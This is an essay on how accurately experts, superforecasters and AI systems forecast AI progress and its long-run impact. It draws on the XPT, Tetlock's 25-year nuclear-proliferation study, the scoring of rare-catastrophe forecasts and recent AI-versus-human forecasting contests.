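In the XPT, experts gave the Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three benchmarks were between 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives 65, so the outcomes would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by closer to 3 to 1 if they all came from a single surprise.

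Misses in different years are better evidence of a lasting bias, and there have been several. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, LEAP's panel began in 2025, and forecasters gave the 5% chance of a Millennium solution in the summer of 2026, after seeing several earlier predictions fail. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well elsewhere have repeatedly produced estimates that were too low, though he adds that some experts see no special problem. Forecasting in general does seem to work. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which events happened about as often as forecasters predicted, although forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

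Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that forecasters can correct at least part of the bias. He had often set his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one that began that year, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that the next step will be from 10% to 12% is far too low. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025.

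### From capabilities in 2026 to impact in 2040

If experts have underestimated what AI can do, it seems justified to move their forecasts of when a capability will arrive somewhat earlier, though not necessarily to raise all their long-run estimates. Murphy and colleagues stressed that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies. Todd finds that these executives were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

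Forecasts of impact also depend on how quickly people adopt AI and what happens when they do. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give very advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. She puts the chance that AI will transform society by 2040 at 40% if very advanced AI arrives by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, or 19%. After the results of 2026, she raises the chance of very advanced AI by 2030 to 60%, and her overall forecast rises to 28%. But if she also lowers the 40% to 25% because AI has solved famous mathematical problems without visibly changing economic growth, her forecast returns to 19%.

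Either revision could be too large. Adoption may only be delayed, as it was with electricity, and today's small effects on growth are weak evidence about the effects in 2040. The example shows only that the same two years of news can lead forecasters to raise one part of a long-run forecast and lower another.

Superforecasters in the XPT underestimated AI's abilities, but that doesn't show that their low estimates of extinction risk were also wrong. Most of their disagreement with the experts remained when the organisers asked both groups to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. That remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do, which no benchmark has tested.

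A few of the XPT's unresolved questions are more relevant to AI's long-run impact. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Forecasts over twenty-five years

There is little direct evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades, because testing a ten-year forecast takes ten years. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, with believers citing old predictions that came true and skeptics citing famous failures.

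*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few systematic studies. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the answers using the Brier score, on which lower is better.

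| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters. They also beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. When these specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation.

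These results suggest that some people can forecast 25 years ahead when they understand what drives the outcome. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose outcomes that change slowly, and admit to "loading the methodological dice" by asking easy questions about a calm period. AI's abilities change quickly, and forecasters have no past cases of societies transformed by AI to draw on.

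The 1997 group also gave probabilities of nuclear war, and their answers show why a good record can mislead. Proliferation specialists put the chance within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse than the others if one had. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same figures, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't help improve the long-run estimate.

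Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same weakness. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median AI expert gave 0.35%. If none happens, the superforecasters will score slightly better. But there would be a 99.65% chance of that outcome even if the experts' figure were exactly right, so it would provide almost no evidence about which group judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it penalizes missing one much more severely, but it doesn't make years without a disaster any more informative.

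### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. ForecastBench uses questions that resolve fairly soon, drawn from prediction markets and from economic and other data. The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

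In direct contests, too, AI systems appear to be catching up with human forecasters. On Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' lead in summer 2026 at 0.26 points, which was far from statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still outperformed every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

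Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that some AI systems may largely be copying market prices. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Copying market prices is a sensible way to forecast next month's interest rate, but no market offers an informed price for AI's effect on society in 2040.

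Long-run questions about AI also tend to be conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test. AI systems have also made the same errors as human forecasters about AI progress. Both gave only a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026. An AI estimate for 2100 may therefore match the superforecasters' only because it relies on the same assumptions.
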